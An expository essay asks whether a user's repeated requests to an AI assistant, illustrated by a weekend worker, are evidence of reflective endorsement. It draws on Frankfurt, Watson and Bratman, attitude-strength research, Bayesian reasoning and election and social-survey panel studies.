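# Attitude stability across AI conversations as evidence of reflective endorsement

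## What reflective endorsement is and why stability might reveal it

Reflective endorsement means approving, on reflection, of having a desire and being moved by it. Philosophers use the idea to distinguish the motives a person approves of from those the person merely acts on. Psychologists and survey researchers study a related subject, temporal stability, which is how little an attitude or answer changes between occasions. People often bring the same preference to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in conversation after conversation, and this stability might be a sign that they have thought about the preference and approve of it.

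Suppose a user has ten separate conversations with an assistant over two months, each time asking for help with working through the weekend. One Friday, the user wants a plan for fitting a backlog of reports into Saturday and Sunday. A week later, the user asks for a polite message to get out of a Sunday lunch, and after that for a way to stay alert through a second long afternoon. The wording varies, but the underlying wish stays the same. Does the user approve of spending weekends like this, or just keep doing it?

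### Desires and approval of desires

A desire usually has several effects at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge if she has to wait, find the thought of tea pleasant, and notice her mind returning to it. The weekend worker's desire to work, like Nora's desire for tea, is a first-order desire, meaning a desire for a thing or an action.

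People also have higher-order desires, about which desires to have or act on. One person may want to work on Saturday but wish they felt less drawn to their inbox, while another may be glad they want to work and hope the desire lasts. Both can send an assistant the same request.

Endorsement belongs to this higher level. Several theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) hold that people who endorse their motives act with their own permission, while a motive they repudiate has power over them without their authority. Philosophers disagree about what endorsing a motive involves (a higher-order desire, a judgment of value, a long-term plan), and Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that the word covers two distinct things. The rough idea is enough for the example of the weekend worker. Endorsement is different from good sense, though,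 since a person can endorse a schedule that is wrecking their health or disown one that does them no harm.

Developers of assistants have reasons to want to know which it is. In Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, reliance on the assistant is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. If the same person had said they wanted to become a better programmer, handing over the code might not serve them. The word "would" allows the endorsement to be hypothetical. The weekend worker may never have thought about weekends, in which case they haven't actually approved of anything, and we can only guess what they would say if they thought about it.

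Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. If the weekend worker endorses the arrangement, those aims mostly agree, and the assistant should help with the plan. If the worker doesn't, helping smoothly for two months starts to look like a disservice. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly calls for assistants that try to understand users' goals and help them reach their own best decisions, without steering them.

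A user's satisfaction in the moment is a poor guide to reflective endorsement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really theirs, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe forms were rare, and the most common appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings might also reflect a robust human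 wish to defer, so the ratings do not prove that users were approving of something against their own interests, but they do show that a thumbs-up cannot be treated as endorsement.

In the same study, privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, which often don't show the user's values, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than the harm itself. By values they meant deeper guiding principles that hold across situations, as opposed to shallow preferences that operate only in particular instances. Such principles should show up in more than one conversation, which is why stability is attractive as evidence of them.

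### What makes an attitude strong

In *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) define an attitude as a general, relatively enduring evaluation of an object, which can range from extremely negative to extremely positive. The object can be a person, an issue or, as here, the practice of working at weekends. This definition requires a little stability, since it excludes fleeting reactions.

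Some attitudes are much firmer than others, and for a long time researchers called the firmer ones "strong" without agreeing on what that meant. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, recount how Krosnick and Petty addressed this in 1995 by defining strong attitudes by their consequences, durability and impact. A durable attitude persists over time and resists attempts to change it. An attitude with impact affects a person's other judgments, how they handle information and how they behave. An assistant can learn something about persistence from ten sessions and, if the user really does cancel the lunches, something about behaviour. It learns almost nothing about resistance unless somebody has argued with the user in the meantime.

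Other properties of an attitude help predict its strength but are not part of the definition of strength. They include certainty (how sure the person is of the attitude), importance (how much it matters to them), knowledge about the object, and low ambivalence (few mixed feelings). These predictors are fallible. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, report mixed support for both certainty and ambivalence as predictors of stability.

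Defining attitude strength by its consequences leaves its causes open. Eaton and colleagues argue that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for outcomes that attitudes reach in many different ways. They base this partly on Visser's 1998 data about capital punishment and legal abortion. A statistical model that treated importance and knowledge as signs of one underlying trait fitted those data badly, with error indices of 0.37 and 0.39 for the two issues, where 0.06 or less is acceptable. A model with two separate traits scored 0.03 and 0.06. In another study, importance and certainty were both associated with an intention to vote, but only importance predicted who voted. So two people can hold equally lasting attitudes for quite different reasons, and we can't identify those reasons from how long the attitudes last.

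This research also doesn't fully address the question about the weekend worker, because attitude strength describes the person's evaluation of weekend work, while endorsement concerns their view of being moved by that evaluation. An attitude could be durable and have a large impact even if the person would be glad to lose it.

### The case for stability as a proxy

Reflective endorsement cannot be observed directly, but there are good reasons to use stability as a proxy, an observable sign that stands in for it. Whims pass, so someone who wants to work through a weekend because of one bad Thursday will probably not ask for help with another in week seven. Considered commitments tend to last, partly because a person who has already weighed the obvious objections has less reason to change course when they come up again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories of autonomy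 that tie a person's own point of view to long-term plans, values or relatively stable cares, each of which would normally be visible over two months of conversations.

The proxy also suits the information an assistant has. If it can draw on earlier sessions, it has a record of what the user requested over time, but not of the thinking behind those requests. It could ask, but Askell and Carlsmith count moralizing and needless checking-in among the ways an assistant can fail people, and they warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Users would soon tire of an assistant that opened every Friday session by asking whether they truly approved of the plan. The assistant can look for a pattern in past requests without interrupting the user.

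There is some evidence both that stable attitudes matter more and that they come from thought. Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, surveyed 477 UK adults three times at monthly intervals, starting in December 2020, about six ways of protecting oneself and others from COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering in public. They measured stability by comparing each person's answers at the first two surveys, partly by counting how many attitude items had changed. Stable attitudes predicted later behaviour better than unstable ones did, including behaviour at the third survey. This supports the first claim, in that people are more likely to act on a stable attitude.

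The second half had less support. Importance was the best predictor of stability when the researchers tested all eight of their predictors together. How much thought people said they had given to a behaviour, the measure nearest to reflection, did not reliably predict stability, either alone or alongside the others. Conner and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Haugtvedt and Petty found more stability in attitudes that people had thought through, using a measure that did not rely on self-report. The difference in measures may explain the difference in results. Pandemic precautions are also an unusual sample of human preferences, and the researchers doubt how far the findings generalise. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that lasting attitudes are mostly the ones people have thought through.

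### Other reasons why a request comes back

At least five things besides endorsement can keep a preference in place from one session to the next.

- Habit or compulsion. Friday evening comes, the laptop is open, and the user asks for a weekend plan because that is what they do on Friday evenings. They may even wish they didn't.
- A fixed way of asking. The user always frames the matter as "how do I get through this backlog?", and never as "how should I spend Sunday?". The answer is stable because the question is, and a different question might bring out a different preference.
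- Repeated exposure or statement. Meeting an idea again and again, or putting it into words again and again, can firm up an opinion with no new reason in its favour.
- Consistency pressure, the pull to match what one has said or done before because one has said or done it. Having told the assistant in March that weekends are for catching up, the user feels awkward about saying otherwise in April.
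- The system's own influence. The assistant may have suggested the Saturday plan to begin with, or agreed too readily when the user did, and a memory feature may carry the preference into later sessions without the user raising it.

The list is not complete. A manager who sets Monday deadlines would also produce ten requests, whatever the user thinks of them.

Habit is an especially awkward rival because it can produce the same behaviour as real value does. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) contains a model of this for time spent on an online platform. The model splits the user into a deliberate part, "system 2", and an impulsive part, "system 1". System 2 gets an average value v from each step of a visit, and each step costs W in time. After each step system 2 wants to go on with probability q, which the model calls span. Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 keeps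 the visit going with probability p at each step, called moreishness. The user's expected net benefit from a visit is then

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term covers the steps the user wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and the second covers the unwanted steps that follow, p/(1 − p) of them on average. If v = 2 and W = 1, a user with q = 0.9 and p = 0 stays for ten steps on average and ends up 10 units better off. A user with q = 5/6 and p = 0.8 also stays for ten steps on average, six wanted and four unwanted, but ends up only 2 units better off, a difference that average visit length doesn't reveal.

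In this model, a return visit is better evidence of net value to the user than a long visit. System 2, the deliberate part of the mind, decides whether to visit at all and decides against it when the expected benefit is negative, so returning indicates net value as long as the user estimates that value accurately. This inference also requires that System 2 made the decision to return, which is uncertain for someone who opens the assistant every Friday out of habit.

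### What ten sessions are worth

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true than if a rival is true. Multiplying one's prior odds by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards. The numbers below are only illustrations.

Recurrence is good evidence against a whim but weak evidence against a habit. Suppose the weekend worker is equally likely at the start to endorse the preference or to have it on a whim. If the chance that the request recurs across the ten sessions is 0.8 under endorsement and 0.1 under a whim, the likelihood ratio is 8, so recurrence moves the odds from 1:1 to 8:1 and the probability of endorsement from 0.5 to about 0.89. If the alternative is instead a habit, which would produce the same run of requests with probability 0.7, the ratio is 8/7, or about 1.14,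 and the probability of endorsement rises only to about 0.53.

For an AI assistant, whim and habit will usually both be possible alternatives to endorsement. If endorsement starts with a probability of 0.5 and whim and habit with 0.25 each, then after ten sessions endorsement stands at about 0.67, habit at 0.29 and whim at 0.04. Nearly all of endorsement's rise comes from ruling out whim, since endorsement only goes from twice as probable as habit to about 2.3 times as probable.

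Counting the sessions one by one does not help, because the 0.8 and the 0.7 already describe the whole run of requests. Raising 8/7 to the tenth power gives about 3.8, which would put the probability of endorsement rather than habit at 0.79, but that calculation treats each session as independent evidence. Once a habit has produced five Friday requests, a sixth is about as likely as it would be from someone who had thought the matter over.

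This result depends mostly on the 0.7, the probability that habits and the other rival explanations would sustain a preference over two months. If that probability were 0.3, the same ten sessions would raise the probability of endorsement from 0.5 to about 0.73. If it were 0.8, the probability of endorsement would stay at 0.5.

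## Whether persistence is part of endorsement, from Frankfurt's addicts to Bratman's policies

If endorsement only tends to make a preference last, then ten weekend requests are a sign of endorsement that other causes can also produce. Some philosophers hold instead that lasting in the right way, or at least having no inclination to change, is part of endorsing a desire. Anyone who observed that kind of lasting would be observing part of the endorsement itself, and would have less to infer.

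### Three addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt started this discussion with his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in *Free Will*, Watson 1982). The essay describes three drug addicts with the same physiological condition. All three take the drug whenever the craving comes because they cannot resist it.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but fails every time. He wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. Wanting to have a desire is not enough. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand the patients better, without ever wanting to act on it.

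The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. So his desire moves him both because he is physiologically addicted and because he wants it to move him. The wanton addict may be clever about getting the drug, and may also want to leave it alone, but he never considers which of his desires he would like to act on. Frankfurt counts all small children as wantons and thinks adults can act wantonly too.

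A record of when each man takes the drug would look the same for all three. An observer who began by giving each type a probability of one third would still give each one third after a hundred days of records. But one man fights the craving, one protects it and one leaves it alone.

Frankfurt did not require the willing addict to think much about what he wants. In a footnote, he allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. This standard is weaker than approval on reflection, and it left him open to an objection.

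### Where the higher orders stop

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. Adding it to a conflict of desires doesn't explain why it should have any special claim to be the person's own view. Someone might not care which of their second-order volitions wins, and would then be a wanton about second-order volitions. A third-order desire would raise the same question again.

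Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop a person from forming desires of ever higher orders, but that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary because a person's refusal to continue gives no reason for stopping there.

Watson's own account relies on values, the principles and ends that a person would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. He warns that some desires colour a person's judgment while they last, so that the person thinks the desired thing worthwhile only while they want it. If the weekend worker thinks well of working weekends only when it is Friday evening, ten Friday evening sessions will record the same coloured judgment ten times.

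Frankfurt tried again in his 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness", which Rostbøll (2004) reconstructs in detail in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*. This time he compared commitment to arithmetic. Someone who has done a sum could keep checking it forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if they have no remaining doubt and believe that any further accurate check would give the same answer. A commitment to a desire is decisive in the same way if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require a change of mind. Frankfurt calls people "wholehearted" when they have no conflict left among their higher-order desires.

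On this account, a committed person expects their view to remain stable under review, and they can be wrong about that. Two months without any review would not test the expectation.

The weakness of this answer is that people can make decisions they don't really stand behind. Rostbøll, who takes this point from the philosopher Michael Bratman, thinks it is why Frankfurt later stopped treating decision as the basis of identification.

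### Satisfaction

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt required that the person have a higher-order desire in favour of the first-order one and be satisfied with that higher-order desire. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) quotes his definition of satisfaction as a state of the whole psychic system that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". Satisfaction doesn't require a belief, a feeling or a decision, so the person has nothing further to approve of and the regress stops.

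This brings endorsement very close to stability. If the weekend worker approves of the arrangement and has no tendency to change that approval, they should still approve next month unless something disturbs it. But an attitude can last without being endorsed, as the unwilling addict's craving has for years despite constant efforts to get rid of it. Satisfaction can also be brief, since a person may be fully satisfied in March with something they want to undo by May.

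Satisfaction also doesn't imply resistance to change, which is the other half of what psychologists mean by a durable attitude. Frankfurt's satisfied person may know that a change would make things better overall and still have no interest in making it, but they might find it acceptable if it came. So someone who stops working weekends the first time a friend suggests a walk could have been satisfied with working them until then.

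But people fail to change things for many reasons besides satisfaction. Peeters, drawing partly on the philosopher David Velleman, lists resignation, depression, boredom and laziness as states that would pass for satisfaction. A worker too tired to imagine a different weekend, for example, has no tendency to change anything. *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance* describes a related problem. A person with melancholic depression may fail to form the desire they most want to act on. They might want to want a free Sunday without ever coming to want one, and they could look content to anyone watching.

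Frankfurt's best reply, already in the 1992 essay, is that the absence of any urge to change must be reflective and come from the person's "understanding of and evaluation of how things are with him". This excludes the exhausted worker, whose exhaustion prevents any change. It also excludes a habit the person has never examined, but allows one they have noticed, thought about and left alone.

Rostbøll doubts that satisfaction can both rest on an evaluation and stop the regress. Evaluating one's condition seems to involve comparing it with something and taking a stance, and satisfaction stopped the regress only because it involved no stance. But Frankfurt may have an answer, since an evaluation can leave someone with no interest in changing things without itself needing approval, much as checking a sum can leave someone with no urge to check it again. If so, his reply succeeds against exhaustion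 and unexamined habit. It also means that satisfaction depends both on whether a person stays put and on why.

Frankfurt instead accepts resignation. In his 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) holds that people consent to their desires "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation", and that either kind of consent makes the desires their own. This usually happens without effort or notice, and he calls it "the default condition". That is a reasonable account of which desires belong to a person, but it is too broad as an account of reflective endorsement. Someone who sighs that working weekends is just how they are has consented to the desire, but we wouldn't normally say that they approve of it.

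### Policies that organise a life

*Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman, 2000) describes human agents as reflecting on their motives, forming plans and policies that organise their activity, and seeing themselves as persisting through projects that take time. Bratman uses these features to explain what it is for a person to endorse a desire. His central idea is the self-governing policy, a general intention about which of one's desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do, and how much weight to give them. The weekend worker might have a policy of giving a lot of weight to the wish to finish the reports and none to the dread of looking lazy.

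Watson's question applies here too, since a policy is also just something in the person's head. What gives it "authority to speak for the agent," as Bratman puts it in a phrase Franklin quotes? Bratman's answer is that policies help to make someone the same person over time. *Self-Governing Policies* (Muckle, 2023) traces this idea to a Lockean approach to personal identity. On broadly Lockean views, someone remains the same person through an overlapping series of psychological links, such as memories and intentions later carried out. Plans supply many of these links. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes how a plan settles a question so that the person needn't keep reopening it, raises new questions about means, rules out options that don't fit, and refers to earlier and later plans. A policy that links a person's thought and action over time in these ways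 gets its authority from doing so, and no third-order desire has to approve it.

So persistence does help to make up endorsement in Bratman's account, but only certain kinds of persistence do.

The later intention has to be the earlier one carried forward. In Bratman's example, someone decides in advance how to answer certain questions at an evening interview and works out part of the answer, then returns to the plan that evening and fills in the rest. Intentions that merely resemble each other, such as a fresh urge to work every Friday, are not connected in this way.

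A person can also keep a general plan or policy while changing its details. A law student who switches from criminal law to tort law has kept the plan to get a law degree. If the student has conclusive reason to switch, sticking with criminal law would be stubbornness. Similarly, a worker who moves from Saturdays to Sunday mornings may be following one policy throughout.

Forced persistence doesn't count toward endorsement. Ulysses manages himself effectively when he is tied to the mast, but he is not governing himself while the sirens sing. Similarly, a worker might have a perfect Saturday attendance record because he signed an agreement to pay a fine for each one he missed.

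Bratman also discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He chooses his mother, then reconsiders and chooses to fight. He governs himself on both occasions because each choice comes from something he values, but switching leaves him less self-governing over time. Persistence would therefore have added to his self-governance, even though he can't rank the reasons on each side.

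Bratman admits that his first argument for this, that plans are for settling questions over time, is inconclusive. A critic can answer that they are for settling questions only while the person thinks the reasons strongly favour the plan. His second argument compares one person at different times with several people acting together. Partners in a shared project each intend to carry it out partly through the other's intentions, and they fit their detailed plans to each other's. Someone following a plan has a similar relation to their earlier and later selves, although influence can run only forwards. The comparison is a fair argument that continuity matters to running a life, but a weaker one that a person must persist in order to approve of something now, since Sartre's young man could approve of each choice on the day he made it.

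### An addict with a plan

Planning can also serve a desire that the planner rejects. Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, imagines an addict who has not abandoned his resolution to give up drugs but makes a plan to buy some anyway. He gets as far as his dealer's doorstep and paces up and down. His resolution might pull him away, but so might his fear of the dealer, which he has to overcome every time he buys. If he ran away out of fear, with the plan still in place, he would be failing by the plan's own standard. Hinchman calls this "akrasia within akrasia", where akrasia means acting against one's own better judgment.

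So the addict's intention has the stability that planning gives. It directs him to means, holds firm against temptation, and makes it irrational for him to flee. Yet the action isn't fully attributable to him, because it expresses his addiction and goes against the judgment he identifies with. Hinchman concludes that an intention's rational stability can't depend on whether the intention is really the agent's own. It is enough that the agent claims the action as his own while planning. This addict does so by picturing a future in which he won't regret buying "just one more time".

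Bratman could reply that the plan to visit the dealer is about means, and that the addict has no policy of treating his craving as a reason. If anything, his standing resolution gives the craving no weight. He also lacks the fairly coherent standpoint that Bratman requires for self-government even at a single moment. This defence works well for a single lapse, but less well for an addict who has bought drugs "just one more time" every week for years and has a settled routine for doing it. His plans would refer to one another, fit together and rule out competing options, all for the sake of something he has resolved to stop. Plan-like persistence therefore counts towards endorsement only when it belongs to a policy about what to treat as a reason and no standing resolution opposes it.

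### How the desire came about

Even if the weekend worker has thought about their weekends, has no inclination to change, and follows a policy that has held for years, they may not have passed every test that matters. The historical objection is that how they came to be this way matters too. Watson raises this problem against Frankfurt, and admits in a footnote that it also applies to his own account. The citizens of *Brave New World* may well have exactly the desires they want to have. Nothing compels them against their will, so an account designed to explain compulsion gives no grounds for objecting to their condition.

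The philosopher Alfred Mele gives an example similar to the weekend worker. Ann does philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth cares about other things as well, until their dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth now approves of her working week as firmly as Ann does, but Mele denies that she is autonomous in the way Ann is. John Christman judges autonomy by the person's own view of how a desire developed. Roughly, the desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted it had they attended to it.

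People can form adaptive preferences without being brainwashed. Jon Elster's term covers cases in which people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. A worker whose friends stopped inviting them to Sunday lunch might come to prefer a quiet day with the reports. Elster distinguished addiction from sour grapes because addiction has more to do with the nature of the drug. But Rostbøll suspects that something similar can happen with second-order attitudes, when a willing addict who can't resist the craving comes to approve of it. The craving would then be producing the approval. An assistant's earlier suggestions could also be part of how such attitudes form.

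Frankfurt denies that endorsement needs a good history. In his view, what matters is "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves", whatever brought us to this point. He is arguing against Aristotle's idea that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. His case on responsibility is strong, because people can take responsibility for what their upbringing gave them even though nobody chooses their upbringing. His argument is weaker against the objection that approval can adapt to desire. If an addict's craving produced his approval of it, that approval is not an independent judgment, and he would probably have approved whatever the merits of the drug.

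### What recurrence would tell an observer

The weekend worker's desire is presumably weaker than the addicts' craving, which they never manage to resist. Suppose an unwilling worker resists in one week out of ten, and that the weeks are independent. The chance of ten requests in a row is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. If a willing worker would ask every time, an unbroken run favours willingness over unwillingness by nearly three to one. But it doesn't distinguish a willing worker from a wanton one who also asks every time. Requests about the desire itself would be more useful, since a willing worker would ask how to stay keen on Saturday work and an unwilling one would ask how to stop opening the laptop.

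If endorsement requires satisfaction, an unbroken run of requests for a plan shows that no tendency to change has been strong enough to interrupt it. The observer still has to find out whether the worker has evaluated the arrangement. One conversation in which the worker considered a free weekend and decided against it would help more than several further requests. If resigned consent is enough, as in Frankfurt's later lectures, the observer should start by assuming that the desire is probably the worker's own, and look mainly for signs that it isn't.

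For Bratman, the links between sessions matter more than their number. Suppose a worker says in April that they have decided to give up Saturdays until the audit, and in May that the audit has moved to June and the plan should be extended to match. These two conversations are better evidence of a policy than ten unconnected requests, and the persistence they reveal is part of governing oneself over time. Given the case of Hinchman's addict, an observer would also want to know whether the worker has a standing resolution to stop.

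A run of requests cannot answer the historical objection by itself, however long or well connected it is, because Ann and Beth would produce the same one. The observer would also need to know how the preference began and what else was available at the time. A change in the worker's options could provide some of this information. If the Sunday invitations resumed and the taste for quiet Sundays vanished, adaptation would look more likely, though a person with an autonomous preference may also change their plans when something better turns up.

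## The same question asked again in election panels and a kidney allocation study

Someone who makes up an answer on the spot, with no opinion behind it, has no preference to endorse or disown. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1950s by asking the same people the same question months or years apart. They call such a survey a panel and each round of interviews a wave. The simplest measure is test-retest agreement, which is the share of people who give the same answer when asked again, or the share of answers that stay the same.

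### Thirteen people in twenty

The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse compared their answers to policy questions, such as whether the federal government should make sure that everyone who wants work can find it, whether the United States should give economic help to poorer countries, and whether private business rather than the government should handle "things like electric power and housing".

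On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, and ten would have done so by chance. Converse guessed from the votes of members of Congress that about eighteen in twenty of them would, but he had no repeat interviews with them. Answers were steadier on questions about a visible group of people, such as Black Americans in segregated schools, than on foreign aid. Loyalty to a political party was steadier than any opinion on policy. Answers were least steady on the question about electric power and housing, where the correlation between people's answers in 1956 and 1958 was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

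Converse also found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor, because less had happened in between. He could find only two simple explanations. One was that some people deliberately switched sides every time, which he dismissed as nonsensical. The other was his "black and white" model, in which some people hold a fixed view and everyone else answers at random. Political scientists call these random answers nonattitudes.

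Converse tested the model on the electric power question. If the model is right, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answers should have had no correlation with their 1960 answers. The actual correlation was 0.004. Under the model, the people who didn't switch were a mixture of those with a view and those who happened to guess the same side twice. Given the numbers of each, their correlation should have been 0.47, and it was 0.49.

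Converse had picked a question that suited the model, since the question was abstract and little had happened in those years to change a real belief about it. The model fitted the other questions less well. Converse supposed that a small number of people had really changed their minds on those, and Hill and Kriesi (2001) later added such a group to the model in *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*.

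### Lucky guessers

Suppose that 70% of people give the same yes-or-no answer twice, and that people without a view say yes or no with equal probability. Half of them will match by luck. If h is the share of people who hold a view, then

h + (1 − h)/2 = 0.7,

which makes h 0.4. The other 60% are guessing, and half of those, or 30% of everyone, happen to give the same answer twice. So about 43% of the people who look stable (30 out of 70) are guessing.

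A third wave removes half of the lucky guessers, leaving 15% of the sample alongside the 40% who hold a view. Guessers are then about 27% of the people who have answered consistently, and after ten matching answers they would be about 0.3%. On Converse's typical question, where thirteen people in twenty gave matching answers, the same calculation gives six people with a view and seven lucky guessers. As he pointed out, the model can be used to estimate how many guessers remain among the consistent people, but not to identify them.

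All of this assumes a fair coin. Suppose instead that people with no view agree with whatever the interviewer reads out 80% of the time. Two of their answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 70% of all pairs of answers matched, only about 6% of people would hold a view. Asking a third time would hardly help, since the share of guessers among people who answered consistently would only fall from 91% to 89%. A user who nearly always accepts the first plan an assistant offers is like one of these guessers, and their choices could look very stable even if they had no opinion about the plans.

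### Real views and vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency to vague questions instead. Asked about "things like electric power and housing," someone who firmly believes that the government should build homes but stay out of power stations could honestly agree one year and disagree the next. Achen treated this vagueness as measurement error, the gap between a person's answer and their actual attitude. After estimating this error and correcting for it, he found that nearly all of the inconsistency came from the questions rather than the people.

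Suppose every answer is a fixed attitude plus a fresh random error. The correlation between two waves is then the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people's attitudes. If errors contribute as much variation as attitudes do, the correlation is 0.5, even though nobody has changed their mind. It stays at 0.5 whether the waves are two years apart or four, so the pattern Converse noticed fits Achen's account as well as his own.

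The 0.004 is harder for Achen to explain. If the switchers had real attitudes of varying strength, some would have leaned one way, and their later answers should have shown some trace of it. Converse argued that wording could explain this only if the question drew a firm answer from one group and left everyone else in perfectly balanced conflict. He also found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers on it, almost as stable as party loyalty. Everyone had heard the same wording, so it can't be the whole explanation.

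Zaller and Feldman (1992) took a position in between, arguing that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. The weekend worker might think of the backlog one day and of their tired children the next. Such a person isn't guessing but has no single settled opinion for a survey to measure.

### Several questions instead of one

If answers change because of random error, averaging several questions on the same subject should cancel much of it out. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008 and concluded that stable policy opinions were widespread. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, accepted the method but questioned the conclusion. Averaging also cancels out noise from mixed feelings or from having no real opinion, so a steadier average doesn't show which kind of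 noise it removed.

They therefore looked for people whose answers stayed unstable even after averaging. In one of their panels, interviewers asked Americans in 1972 and 1976 about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance and aid to minorities. The correlation between the two years was 0.43 for a single question and 0.61 for the average of all four. The interviewers also asked where the presidential candidates stood on each issue. The correlation was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who got all four wrong or didn't know. General knowledge of politics made much less difference.

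The same gap appeared in other American and British panels. Adding more questions barely increased the measured stability of people who didn't know the candidates' or parties' positions, though we would expect a larger increase if they had firm views hidden by bad wording. So Achen was right that single questions make people look less stable than they are, but much of the instability seems to be in the opinions themselves.

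Even people who knew their party's position on an issue had views that fluctuated a lot if they disagreed with it, except on abortion and a few other "easy" issues. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of the American public holds stable views on a typical policy issue.

They take no position on which way the causation runs. People may care about an issue, form a view and choose a party that shares it, or they may choose the party first and copy its view. Either kind of person can give the same answer for years, but the second may never have thought about health insurance. They might approve of following their party, but that is different from approving of its view on health insurance.

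### Temporary and lasting changes

When someone gives a new answer, it may be a passing deviation or a lasting change of mind. Zaller and Feldman note that two survey waves aren't enough to tell which. With three waves, we can see whether people who switch keep their new answer.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two simple accounts. In the "active updating" account, a person starts from their previous answer and adds whatever has influenced them since:

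answer now = previous answer + new influences.

The influences carry over into the next answer. In the "settled dispositions" account, the person has a fixed baseline, and influences push them away from it only for the moment:

answer now = baseline + temporary influences.

If people are settled, their first answer should predict their third as well as their second does, but if they are updating, the second should predict it better. Kiley and Vaisey estimated the weight of the second answer relative to the first, which is 0.5 when the two are equally useful and moves towards 1 as people update more. They did this for 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of American adults three times each, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

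One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If those changes were all temporary or mistaken, about half of these people (129) should have repeated their new answer at the third wave, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change. This question's weight, 0.62, was higher than most.

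About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. Where change did last, something outside the person's head often kept it in place. For example, someone who buys a gun still owns it two years later, and someone who starts going to church makes friends there. Views on gay rights also underwent lasting change, during years when political leaders were publicly changing their positions. On some questions, lasting change was concentrated among people aged 30 or under.

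The same researchers used a different statistical method the next year in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They analysed each panel separately, which gave them 536 sets of answers. The settled account fitted better in 71% of these and the updating account in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

"Settled" is slightly misleading, because a person's answers can still jump around as long as the changes don't last. Someone who answered by tossing a coin at every wave would fit the settled account, with a baseline halfway between yes and no. Measurement error also looks just like a temporary change of mind, and Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that it biases their results towards the settled account. So their findings are good evidence that lasting change is uncommon over two to four years, but they don't show that most people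 have firm opinions.

Attitudes may change more over longer periods. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) cites growing evidence that attitudes shift after major life transitions, and uses six long-running panels to test an account that allows for both early influences and later change. Two months of conversations with an assistant usually won't include such a transition. If the weekend worker asks in week six for help planning a free Sunday, the survey findings suggest that the old requests will probably return. But surveys measure opinions years apart, so they are only a rough guide to changes from week to week.

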